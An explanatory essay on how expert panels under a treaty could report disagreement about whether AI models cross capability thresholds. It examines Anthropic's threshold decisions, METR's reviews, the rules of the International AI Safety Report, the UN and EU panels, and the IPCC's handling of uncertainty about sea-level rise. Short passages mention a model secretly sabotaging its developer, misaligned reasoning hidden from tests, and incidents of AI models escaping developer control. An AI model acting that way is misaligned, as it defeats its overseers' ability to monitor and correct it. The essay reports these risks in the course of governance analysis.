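# How expert panels can report disagreement about AI capabilities to states under a treaty

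## What does a split verdict on an AI capability threshold look like?

A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers duties under a treaty, law or company policy once an AI model reaches it. Such abilities might include helping an amateur make a known biological weapon, or doing AI researchers' work well enough to speed up AI development. The duties can include tighter security, limits on who may use the model, or a halt to further training. A split verdict occurs when the specialists who judge whether a model has reached the threshold disagree about the answer or the reasons for it.

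Under a treaty, an expert panel would assess the evidence and report to a decision body of member states, which would choose what to do. If the panel splits, it has to report its disagreement in a form that governments can use: words with defined degrees of certainty, separate opinions, or a range of probabilities. The best form depends on what the members disagree about.

No treaty known to be in force in December 2026 sets a capability threshold for AI models. The European Union's AI Act relies largely on the amount of computation used to train a model as a proxy for its capability. The capability thresholds that specialists have had to apply in practice are ones that AI developers wrote for themselves. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has published its reasoning at length and let outsiders criticise it, so its decisions show in some detail how experts come to disagree.

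### How developers test a model against a threshold

Anthropic sets its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Two of them concern chemical and biological weapons. In a system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model, Anthropic described "CB-1" as the ability to give someone with a basic technical background meaningful help in making a known weapon. "CB-2" is the ability to substitute for the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons. Another threshold concerns automated research and development (R&D). In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model of spring 2026, Anthropic said this threshold would be reached if the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the automation of AI research could dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

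No single test measures whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, so developers use several methods. They give the model automatically scored tasks, ask experts to probe it and grade its help, and run trials with people. For example, Anthropic gave biologists 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, and graders checked each protocol for 18 kinds of critical failure. Anthropic had decided in advance that an average below 1.8 failures would be notable. Participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, compared with 6.6 for those using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

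Anthropic uses the automated tests of research ability as "rule-out" tests. A model that fails them probably lacks the skills it would need to cross the threshold, but a model that passes may or may not have crossed it. Mythos Preview beat the top human performance level on the whole suite, so Anthropic stopped treating the suite as evidence that the model was short of the threshold. The problem has persisted. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

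Scores also depend on capability elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do in a test. One of Anthropic's tasks asks a model to make a piece of low-level code run faster. The company equates a 200-fold speed-up with eight hours of skilled human work and a 300-fold speed-up with forty. Opus 4.6 fell just short of the eight-hour level, at 190-fold, when it used the standard scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). It reached 427-fold, above the forty-hour level, with an experimental scaffold.

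An AI company tests its own models, reports the results and makes the decisions. For Mythos Preview, the most important input was a qualitative judgment by Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, based on talking with employees and watching research get done. Outside reviewers can comment on such judgments but cannot overrule them. In most of the cases below, the reviewer is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models.

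### Sixteen members of staff and one missing answer

In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, carried a "very low" risk of causing a catastrophe through automated R&D. The company also wrote of the threat in general that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood."

By then the tests could not support the finding. Opus 4.6 had come close to the maximum on most tasks in one internal suite. On another it scored 0.613, just above the cutoff of 0.6. Anthropic would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher below that cutoff, which was itself a judgment by the suite's designer. Anthropic's tracking of the pace of progress suggested a steady trend, but the company had low confidence in that result. The remaining evidence was a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether improvements to scaffolding and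 tools had a more than 50 percent chance of turning the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level ("L4") researcher within three months. According to the published result, none of them believed that it met this standard. They thought it could not manage week-long, ambiguous tasks by itself and did not know enough about the organisation to set priorities.

METR obtained the questionnaire and some account of how the count was reached. On 27 April 2026 it gave Anthropic two versions of its verdict, an original on the report as it stood and an update that assumed certain corrections. The update, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, describes how the count of zero came about. Five of the 16 had at first given some answer other than "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic followed up with only those five and concluded that they had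 been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had grown more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five never directly gave the answer that the published sentence attributed to everyone. The accurate result was fifteen answers below 50 percent and one unresolved.

In the summary of its original review, METR called this a significant issue because Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. The update drops that complaint and a smaller one, that the report left out the word "modest", which had qualified the scaffolding improvements in the survey. METR expected Anthropic to fix both.

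METR kept its objections to the survey as evidence in both versions. The lowest answer available was "under 50 percent", so fifteen people who each put the chance at 45 percent would have produced the same published result as fifteen who put it at 1 percent, though only the latter would support a finding of very low risk. METR suggested adding an option such as "under 1 percent", or letting people write in any number. It also objected to the wording. Staff read at the start that the survey was a main input for "ruling out or in" the threshold, and the table with the crucial question was about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that staff could judge the question well at all, since its own experiments on developer productivity had shown how poorly people estimate the effect of AI on their work.

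METR still agreed with the finding of very low risk, though it would probably have rejected that finding on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It was persuaded by its own tests and by the fact that the public had by then used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

METR rates each claim separately for the rigour of the analysis, the adequacy of the information and METR's own agreement. This helps keep readers from missing METR's reservations or mistaking them for disagreement. For the claim that Opus 4.6 was not near full automation of R&D, METR marked significant issues with the rigour but still wrote "agree". For the inference from that claim to "the risk is low for the time being", it wrote "uncertain".

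The format dates from METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which dealt with the danger that a model might secretly work against its developer. There too, METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but disputed part of the reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that the model might do much "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without ever writing it down, in which case the tests would miss it. This possibility slightly lowered METR's confidence but did not change its conclusion. Part of the disagreement was over points that one side could fix once the other had raised them. Drafts of the review had 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and 3 and 9 remained after exchanges with Anthropic, which revised its report during the process.

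### The next survey

Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview and published their initial answers. One thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Four gave the model a 50 percent chance of becoming one with three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected the numbers would fall after a "clarifying dialogue", as they had before, but it did not hold one this time.

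| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 16 | 18 |
| First answers that pointed towards a replacement | 5 | 1 ("already"), 4 ("50 percent chance in three months") |
| Follow-up conversations | With those 5 only | None |
| Result that Anthropic first published | None | The raw counts |
| Result after METR's correction | 15 below 50 percent, 1 without a direct answer | – |

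The published results alone seem to show staff opinion moving from nobody to as many as five people. But the first answers were nearly the same for both models, at five of 16 for the older one and four or five of 18 for the newer, stronger one. Most of the apparent change came from the follow-up procedure. A treaty panel that polls its members, talks to the outliers and polls them again will face the same problem, and a government cannot interpret the final count without knowing what happened between the two polls.

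Anthropic took the survey results to be consistent with Mythos Preview falling short of an entry-level researcher. In *Claude Mythos the System Card*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic should have asked whether the results ruled out the model being a replacement for one, and that they did not (this reading follows a commenter's correction, which removed a stray "not" from his sentence). The two sides disagreed about which conclusion needed proof, not about the survey answers.

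Anthropic had answered that question the other way a year earlier. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards against the misuse of models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It did so because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, as it had been able to do for every earlier model, even though it had not concluded that Opus 4 had crossed it.

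Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress caused by AI, but it held this view "with less confidence than for any prior model". It had begun to combine scores from many benchmarks into one index and to compare the index's recent growth with its earlier growth. The recent rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where the analysts placed the break between the two periods. Interviews with the people involved traced the gains to human research. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public. The index reflected the work that went into building Mythos Preview, so it could not show what the model itself would contribute. Staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive on average, but research also needs computing power, and by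 Anthropic's estimate the effect on overall progress stayed below a factor of two. Early claims that the model had made major discoveries alone turned out to be overstated when examined.

### When the answer itself is in dispute

Anthropic hedged its later decisions more and more. In June 2026 it found that its next model, Mythos 5, did not reach CB-2, but said this judgment was much less clear than for previous models. On 1 September it held the same view of Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, again placed the model below CB-2 and found no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in the company's research.

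Anthropic had meanwhile rewritten its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel weapons, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the new versions. Cotra (2026) summarizes the research threshold's two new conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also be plausibly attributable to AI's automation of that research, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

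Anthropic wrote in its public August report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below a factor of two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

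In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a companion study, METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the study found that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR had no decisive evidence about the cause, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

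Outsiders can check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Much of that evidence could also plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The terms of this review were still better than those of METR's earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied on the company's internal report alone and whose publication Anthropic could have vetoed but did not.

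The same facts then led to at least three positions within a week. Anthropic wrote in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, wrote in a personal capacity that the threshold looked already crossed. Anthropic again decided against declaring a crossing when it presented its next models on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepted Anthropic's decision that the new model fell short of CB-2 but rejected its decision on automated research. Experts can agree about one threshold and split on another for the same model, so a panel would need to report on each threshold separately.

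### Four things experts disagree about

Some of these disputes are about what the tests show. They include whether 16 or 15 people answered the question, whether the recent rate of progress is 1.86 or 4.3 times the earlier one, and whether Opus 4.6 would have done better with another scaffold. These questions have true answers, even if nobody can find them yet, and an expert who is unsure can sensibly give a probability. More data and better tests should bring the experts closer to agreement.

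Experts can also accept every measurement and still disagree about what the threshold's words mean. Anthropic explained some of the five stray survey answers by saying that the respondents had a different threshold in mind. "Drop-in replacement", "modest" scaffolding, "sustained" acceleration and "plausibly attributable" can all be read in more than one way. The baseline in the new research threshold is also open to interpretation, because it depends on when AI began to contribute "much". METR compared recent progress with a period that ran until October 2025, but anyone who thinks AI was already a substantial help by then would want an earlier baseline, which might give a different ratio. The threshold's drafters, or a body with authority to interpret it, would have to settle such disagreements, because tests can't.

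In this kind of split, experts disagree about how far test results carry over to the real world. Anthropic and its critics did not dispute the fourfold productivity gain that staff reported for Mythos Preview, but the inference from that gain to less than a doubling of overall progress needed an argument. METR raised two such points about the February report. Anthropic had used AI research as an early proxy for dangerous research in other fields, which METR thought was likely right but wanted to see argued. METR also noted that a model might carry out all the engineering and experiments while humans kept choosing the direction, which would speed up progress enormously without full automation. The virology trial has a similar gap, since writing a sound protocol is still far from producing a virus in a laboratory. Experts can reasonably give probabilities for questions like these, but the evidence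 is thinner than for a test score, and their estimates will depend heavily on their assumptions about how research or weapon-making works.

The remaining dispute is about how much proof is enough. In May 2025 Anthropic acted because it could not rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. In 2026 it could not fully rule out a crossing, but it did not act because it judged one unlikely. The choice depends on whether it is worse to restrict a harmless model or to leave a dangerous one unrestricted. Experts in machine learning have no special authority on that question, and under a treaty the states would decide it.

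A single number can hide these disputes. Suppose every member of a panel accepts METR's interval of 1.3 to 3 for the total speed-up. If it is a 95 percent interval and the distribution is lognormal, which is symmetrical in ratios, the median is about 1.97 and the probability that progress has at least doubled is about 48 percent. That is the relevant probability if the threshold counts the whole speed-up and only requires that AI be its plausible cause, which is how Cotra summarises the policy. But another member might take Anthropic's phrase "AI-attributable 2× acceleration" to mean that AI's own contribution must amount to a doubling. If AI accounts for 60 percent of the added speed, an invented figure that fits METR's "majority", then the total speed-up *s* must satisfy 1 + 0.6(*s* − 1) ≥ 2. This requires *s* to be at least about 2.67, and the probability of that is about 8 percent.

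These two members agree about every fact, but one reports 48 percent and the other reports 8. The average, 28 percent, would match neither reading of the threshold. A government would also need a decision rule to know whether to act on either figure. If the rule is "more likely than not", both members would report no crossing, though the first would be only just below the cutoff. If the rule is whether the panel can rule out a crossing, both would have to answer that it cannot. A panel that wants to report probabilities therefore has to fix the meaning of the threshold before it asks its members for numbers, or collect separate numbers for each reading.

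## What do the rules of today's AI expert bodies say about disagreement?

Three official groups of AI experts already report to governments, and their rules are the closest existing models for a treaty panel. One group produces the International AI Safety Report, which 30 nations commissioned at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. In 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The European Commission appointed a scientific panel in June 2026 to help enforce the EU's AI Act.

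None of the three bodies decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The EU panel comes closest because it can send the Commission's AI Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert, about a particular model. The other two survey the science as a whole, so they can describe a dispute without resolving it.

| | International AI Safety Report (2024 rules) | UN panel | EU panel |
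|---|---|---|---|
| Who sits | A Chair and the writers he picks, advised by nominees of 30 countries, the EU and the UN | 40 experts in a personal capacity | 60 experts in a personal capacity |
| How a text is adopted | By consensus if possible, otherwise the Chair decides | By "broad consensus", with no stated definition | By a simple majority of all members, for an alert |
| What a dissenter may do | Have a view noted in a footnote or appendix | No stated route | No route in the regulation |
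| Who receives the result | Governments, at the AI summits | UN member states, at a yearly dialogue | The AI Office |

### Whom the members speak for

The rules for the first International AI Safety Report are a short set of principles and procedures in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Governments nominate the members of an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts but does not write them. The Chair, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, chose the writers and senior advisers. The interim edition, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), lists university researchers and serving officials among the nominees, including one official from the US Department of Commerce and one from the European Commission.

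Members of the UN and EU panels serve in a personal capacity. The EU's rules are more detailed. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars experts from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of EU or other European Economic Area countries, with no more than three from any one of those countries.

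These differences affect how governments will interpret a dissent. If an official of the US Department of Commerce rejects a finding, other governments will wonder whether the objection reflects scientific judgment or American trade policy. Having experts serve in a personal capacity reduces this problem but can't remove it.

The three groups also share members. Bengio chaired the interim report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel. Hoda Heidari, Balaraman Ravindran and Teresa Ludermir contributed to the interim report and now sit on the UN panel, while Mantas Mazeika helped write the interim report and sits on the EU panel. If all three groups reach the same conclusion, a government should not count it as three independent opinions.

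### Who settles the text

Under the 2024 procedures, the Chair and the secretariat first try to bring the advisory panel to consensus. If that fails, the Chair decides the disputed point. He also makes the final decisions on the report's scope, writers and wording. This arrangement guarantees a report, and quickly. Bengio's group finished the interim report about six months after the Bletchley summit. It also lets one person settle a question on which 32 nominees have split. Yet according to the interim report's disclaimer, the text does not represent the views of the Chair, any individual contributor or any government. That may be acceptable for a literature review, but a state that has to halt a training run because of a finding will want to know whose finding it is.

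The UK government wrote these procedures for only two publications, the interim report of May 2024 and the full report of January 2025. It called for a review of the procedures before any later report, so they are a precedent but may not apply to today's editions.

The UN panel has no visible tiebreaker of this kind. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) described its mandate as documenting "international scientific consensus and disagreements". It presented the contents as a "broad consensus" and added that no member was expected to endorse every point. Its members affirmed their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" (presumably meaning "unanimous"). In a group of 40, a broad consensus could mean 39 people or 28. The disclaimer also covers the whole report, so a reader can't tell whether members declined to endorse a minor point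 about farming or the claim that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI are lacking.

Only the EU panel has numerical rules. With all 60 seats filled, a qualified alert needs 31 votes, because the regulation requires a majority of all members, not just of those voting. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against.

A smaller group can ask for evidence. If a third of the members (20 of 60) agree, the rapporteur, the member in charge of a task, may ask the AI Office to have the Commission demand documents from a model's provider. The AI Office then considers whether the demand is necessary and proportionate, and it can refuse. The lower threshold makes sense because experts sometimes disagree for lack of data, and a minority that suspects a problem should be able to get that data before it has persuaded the majority.

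But the regulation lets only the rapporteur and the appointed contributors, normally two, see what the provider hands over. The alert needs 31 votes, even though only three people might have read the decisive test results. The other 57 members would have to rely on what those three could tell them without breaching confidentiality. Some of the disagreement would then come from unequal access to the evidence, which a vote count alone would not show.

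The majority rule also fits awkwardly with the standard of proof. The panel may issue an alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, but the Commission can also decide that a model below that threshold has equivalent capabilities or impact.

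If 29 members see reason to suspect a serious risk and 31 do not, the panel sends no alert. Yet the test requires only a reason to suspect a risk, and the shared suspicion of 29 independent specialists seems to be one. The Commission justified the majority rule by the possible consequences of an alert for the provider. Guarding against false alarms in this way is defensible, but it is a policy choice built into the voting rule of a scientific body. Treaty drafters could instead let a third of the panel trigger a closer look and keep the majority requirement for the finding itself.

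### What a member who disagrees can do

Of the three groups, only the one behind the International AI Safety Report had a written procedure for dissent. The secretariat showed the advisory panel an almost final text, and members who still disagreed could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

Only Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, used the option in the interim report, where both entries on the "Differing views" page are his. In one, he objected that the report's tone was excessively negative. He thought readers might conclude that the outlook for humanity was bleak whatever anyone did, which could weaken the report's effect on policymakers. In the other, he asked for future editions to assess the effects of generative AI on education, democratic processes and the supply of information, along with regulations that might limit the harm. He also wanted them to cover human rights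 assessments, whose absence he considered a significant omission.

The entries complain about tone and coverage. Neither disputes a finding about what AI models can do, so the interim report gives no example of the procedure being used to record a split over such a finding. The entries give only Seoighe's name, his country and a few lines of summary, with no evidence, no reply from the Chair and no indication of whether anyone else agreed. Seoighe later described himself as a conduit for Ireland's AI experts, according to Silicon Republic's *'The stakes are high'* (2025), so he may have been passing on several people's views.

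The other 31 nominees did not necessarily agree with everything. The contributors wrote in their conclusion that they continued to disagree on several questions, "minor and major". Some nominees may have thought the text already hedged enough, had too little time, or not wanted to put their country's name to an objection. The UK government reported that for the full report the Chair and writers considered all feedback and included it "where needed". The Chair had the final say on content, and therefore on which feedback to include.

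Most of the disagreement in the interim report, however, is within "the wider expert community". The procedures told the writers to explain where and why that community disagrees. They reported, for example, that experts have no consensus on how likely large-scale unemployment, AI-enabled terrorism or a loss of human control is, or on when these might occur. A government can learn from this where the field stands, but not how the people who examined the evidence for the report would have answered. For a finding on a single model, those people's answers matter more than the field's, because only a few people may have seen the test results.

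The UN panel's mandate has the same ambiguity, since "disagreements" could mean disputes among scientists in general or among the panel's 40 members. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, took it to include the members' own disputes. They argued that the panel had smoothed its differences into a broad consensus, although 40 experts from many disciplines and regions are bound to disagree. They thought the value of such a panel lies in making contested questions visible. They asked it to publish how it handles minority positions and how much agreement it counts as consensus, and to release records of its deliberations. Where members disagree, they wanted the panel to explain each position and its basis, using calibrated language for the strength of the evidence.

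Tucker and colleagues overstated one detail when they quoted the panel as saying that "no member endorses every point". The panel wrote that no member is *expected* to, so most of them may endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues also called it unclear whether governments can filter the panel's reports, as they do with the climate summaries that they approve line by line. The panel addressed this in its disclaimer by claiming full discretion over the content, but it did not describe the process behind that claim.

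Their main complaint is justified. According to the panel's executive summary, the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The summary gives no probability for this outcome and doesn't report how many members would have chosen a stronger or weaker word than "may". Tucker and colleagues also noted that the panel warned against relying on AI developers' safety assessments, but drew heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them for its own claims about capabilities. Members could easily disagree about how far to trust such evidence, and readers of the consensus text would not know.

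The EU regulation does not mention minority opinions. According to the text of Article 90 of the AI Act on ai-act-law.eu, an alert from the panel must at least include a contact point at the provider, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons, plus any other information the panel considers relevant. A majority could attach a dissent under that last item, but it does not have to. It also does not have to report the vote, so an alert that passed by 31 to 29 could look the same as a unanimous one.

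When an alert fails, the 29 members on the losing side have no formal way to tell the AI Office what they think. The Office will probably learn their views anyway, because it helps run the panel's secretariat. The members could speak publicly, but the regulation bars them from disclosing confidential information, so they might have to leave out the evidence that convinced them.

The panel could fix much of this in its own rules of procedure, which may add detail to the way it issues alerts. It adopts those rules by simple majority, but only on a proposal from the secretariat and with the secretariat's agreement. The AI Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre provide the secretariat, so the experts cannot create a right of dissent without the consent of the institution they advise. The rules must also cover voting, "including through silence procedure", in which a text passes unless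 somebody objects before a deadline. That saves time on a panel of 60 people, but it doesn't distinguish members who agree from members who haven't read the text. The regulation requires the panel to publish its rules, but the European Commission's page on the panel, as updated on 5 November 2026, lists only the members' names, biographies and declarations.

### An Oxford proposal: footnotes for states

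Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), three researchers connected with the University of Oxford, responded to an early draft of the UN resolution on the panel with a design that gave the right of dissent to governments. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, they proposed that a committee of 15 to 20 independent experts write a yearly report and that a council of 40 member states approve it.

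The experts would adopt their report by consensus and follow a norm of including "all credible positions on an issue", partly to show governments how much uncertainty there is. The text would then go to the council, where any state could add a footnote of dissent. The states would need a two-thirds majority to change the experts' wording, or to approve the whole report if they could not reach consensus. Separate advisory councils for industry and civil society could also add footnotes, but only if their members were unanimous.

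Morse and colleagues compared the footnotes to reservations, which let a state join a treaty without accepting a particular paragraph. They argued mainly that a panel reporting every year on a fast-moving technology cannot let one government hold up the text, and that a footnote allows that government to object without blocking everyone else. They also expected that states with some influence on a report would take it more seriously.

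This design has a weakness for a report on capability thresholds: 27 states, two-thirds of a council of 40, could rewrite a technical finding, and the experts would have no footnote of their own to preserve the original wording. The working groups under the expert committee would publish their drafts before the final report, so some trace would remain. But a government that read only the final version would see the dissents of states and the views the experts had thought credible, but not how many experts held each view.

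The General Assembly instead chose a single panel of 40 people serving in a personal capacity, so governments do not vote on the text. This structure also left out the footnotes that Morse and colleagues had proposed, and the panel did not announce a substitute for them in its first report.

### Who receives the result

Both survey reports go to large meetings of governments. Bengio's group presented its interim report at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and the full one in Paris in February 2025. The UN panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva. According to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the panel will prepare its next annual report for a second dialogue in New York in May 2027, with shorter briefs on particular topics in between. Neither group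 may tell governments what policy to adopt.

The delegates at these meetings can do little to resolve a disagreement that the experts have not explained. The UN panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. If the panel's members disagree about such a model, most of the states reading the report cannot work out who is right.

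A qualified alert goes to one body, the AI Office, which has the power to act and must process the alert within two weeks of receiving a complete version. If the Office asks for more information, the alert is incomplete until that information arrives, so a contested case could take considerably longer. The Office then either closes the alert or takes further steps, such as demanding documents, evaluating the model or requesting measures from the provider. An alert can also lead the Commission to designate the model as one with systemic risk, which brings duties on risk assessment, cybersecurity and the reporting of serious incidents. If the Office acts, a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel advise on the measures. The regulation does not reserve any of those places for a member who voted against the alert.

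The EU panel is still at an early stage. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting about incidents in which AI models had escaped their developers' control. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests, which required OpenAI and Anthropic to list every case in which a model had breached containment. When the members first met in person, on 23 November, they were still deciding the scope of their initial work on subjects including model evaluations, loss of control, and chemical and biological risks. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published two days later, does not mention a qualified alert.

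## What is lost when a divided panel gives a single answer?

A divided panel can still give governments a single answer by settling on wording that all its members accept, leaving out whatever they can't agree on, or taking a vote. The UN panel and Bengio's group both had good reasons to aim for a common text.

The officials who receive a report usually can't judge a technical dispute themselves, so a single finding spares them a choice they would probably make badly. A single finding also gives policy a firmer base. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) warns that rules for AI will be unstable as long as scientists disagree about what the technology is and what it can do. The paper points to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments, whose reports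 gave the Paris Agreement its scientific foundation.

A common text also makes it harder for a state to choose the expert opinion it prefers. If a treaty panel published three opinions about a model, the government of the developer's home country could quote the mildest one and still claim to be following the panel.

When a panel's authority rests on agreement, a critic needs only one credible dissenter to attack the whole finding. Kevin Rudd, then Australian prime minister, appealed to this kind of authority shortly before the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit, when he invoked the conclusion of 4,000 scientists against politicians who treated climate science as unsettled. Hulme explains in *Scientific Consensus-seeking* that many people expect trained scientists who see the same evidence to reach the same conclusion, and take open disagreement as a sign of bias or too little effort. That expectation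 is doubtful, because in an experiment Hulme cites, groups of similarly qualified experts reached quite different conclusions from identical data.

Observers of the IPCC have never agreed on what its consensus represents. Some think it includes only what nearly all the scientists could accept, and others think it captures the full range of expert opinion. This ambiguity affected the IPCC's 2007 projection of sea-level rise, which coastal planners around the world were waiting for. A government that reads "the panel finds that the model has not crossed the threshold" would face the same ambiguity.

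### The ice that the range left out

That year the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres between the end of the twentieth century and the 2090s, depending on emissions. Polar ice sheets can raise the sea by melting at the surface or when their glaciers slide faster into the ocean. The models of the time could estimate the surface melting but could not reproduce the faster sliding, which researchers had recently seen in both Greenland and Antarctica.

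The IPCC (2007) summary assumed that the ice would keep flowing at the rate observed from 1993 to 2003 and left any further change out of the range, as a column heading in the table stated. The text added that the upper figures would rise by 10 to 20 centimetres if the flow grew in step with global temperature, and that larger values could not be excluded. The summary left these changes out because published research offered no basis for a number and because there was "no consensus on their magnitude".

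O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, interviewed people involved and traced how the earlier consensus on the West Antarctic Ice Sheet broke down. New observations were the main cause, but the way the IPCC chose and organised its writing teams made agreement harder. According to the extracts in Curry's *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012), nobody they interviewed mentioned pressure to agree, so the IPCC authors do not seem to have pushed one another into false agreement. They declined to give a number for the ice because they had none they could defend. But the table still had an upper end, and many readers took it for the worst case.

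Other IPCC teams had found ways to report disagreement. O'Reilly and colleagues noted that the team working on climate sensitivity, the warming caused by a given rise in carbon dioxide, had shown the full spread of estimates. Another working group had given a range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution to sea-level rise and stated its confidence in that range.

*Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) points out that the IPCC's three earlier reports had also left rapid ice flow out of their sea-level tables. The IPCC authors left it out of those reports because they thought a large Antarctic contribution within a century was improbable, calling it "unlikely" in 1990 and "very unlikely" in 2001. In 2007 their successors left it out because they felt unable to assess the likelihood at all. A reader who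 looked only at the numbers would have missed the change.

Many readers thought the IPCC had lowered its projection of sea-level rise. Stefan Rahmstorf, a climate scientist on the German delegation, wrote on the blog RealClimate (2007) that some articles reported a cut from 88 centimetres to 59, and others a cut to 43. The comparison was wrong because the 2001 figure of 88 included 18 centimetres for uncertainty about land ice, ran to a slightly later date and came from a wider statistical interval. IPCC authors told delegates that, on a comparable basis, the central estimates had gone up slightly. The published range had narrowed even though scientists had become less sure about the ice.

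In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007, excerpted in Grist), Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues criticized the IPCC's emphasis on agreement because it draws attention to the expected outcome, and the number for that outcome then anchors policymakers' thinking. They argued that governments had by then accepted the basic science and needed to hear about the extremes. West Antarctica alone, they noted, holds enough ice to raise the sea by about five metres. They said the IPCC could have used simple empirical estimates or expert elicitation, a fixed procedure for collecting experts' probabilities. Researchers later applied elicitation to the ice sheets. *The Limits of Consensus* also recalled that models of the ozone layer had left out some poorly understood chemical reactions until scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985.

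Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the working group behind the report, and several colleagues called this critique misleading in a letter, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), and pointed to the written caveats in the summary. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues replied in *Response* (2008) that people remember a number in a prominent table and often ignore the qualifications around it. The press coverage supports this claim. The evidence about planners is more mixed. Kopp and colleagues thought that some users may have planned on the partial range alone, but Britain's 2009 assessment took account of the caveat and used the IPCC's figures as a point of comparison for its own high-end scenario.

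*Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) describes at least four options open to the IPCC's 2007 authors: use the flawed models with a warning, publish several rough estimates side by side, label their figures a probable lower bound, or hold the flow constant. They chose the last. Several of them later defended this as the best judgment they could make with what was known, and some of the alternative estimates had not yet passed peer review. Even the lower-bound label would have required them to agree on the direction of the error, and the IPCC text allowed that the flow might slow down. An AI panel could use that label more easily, because its members can report a model's measured score as the least it can do, even though they may disagree about how much better it would do with other scaffolding.

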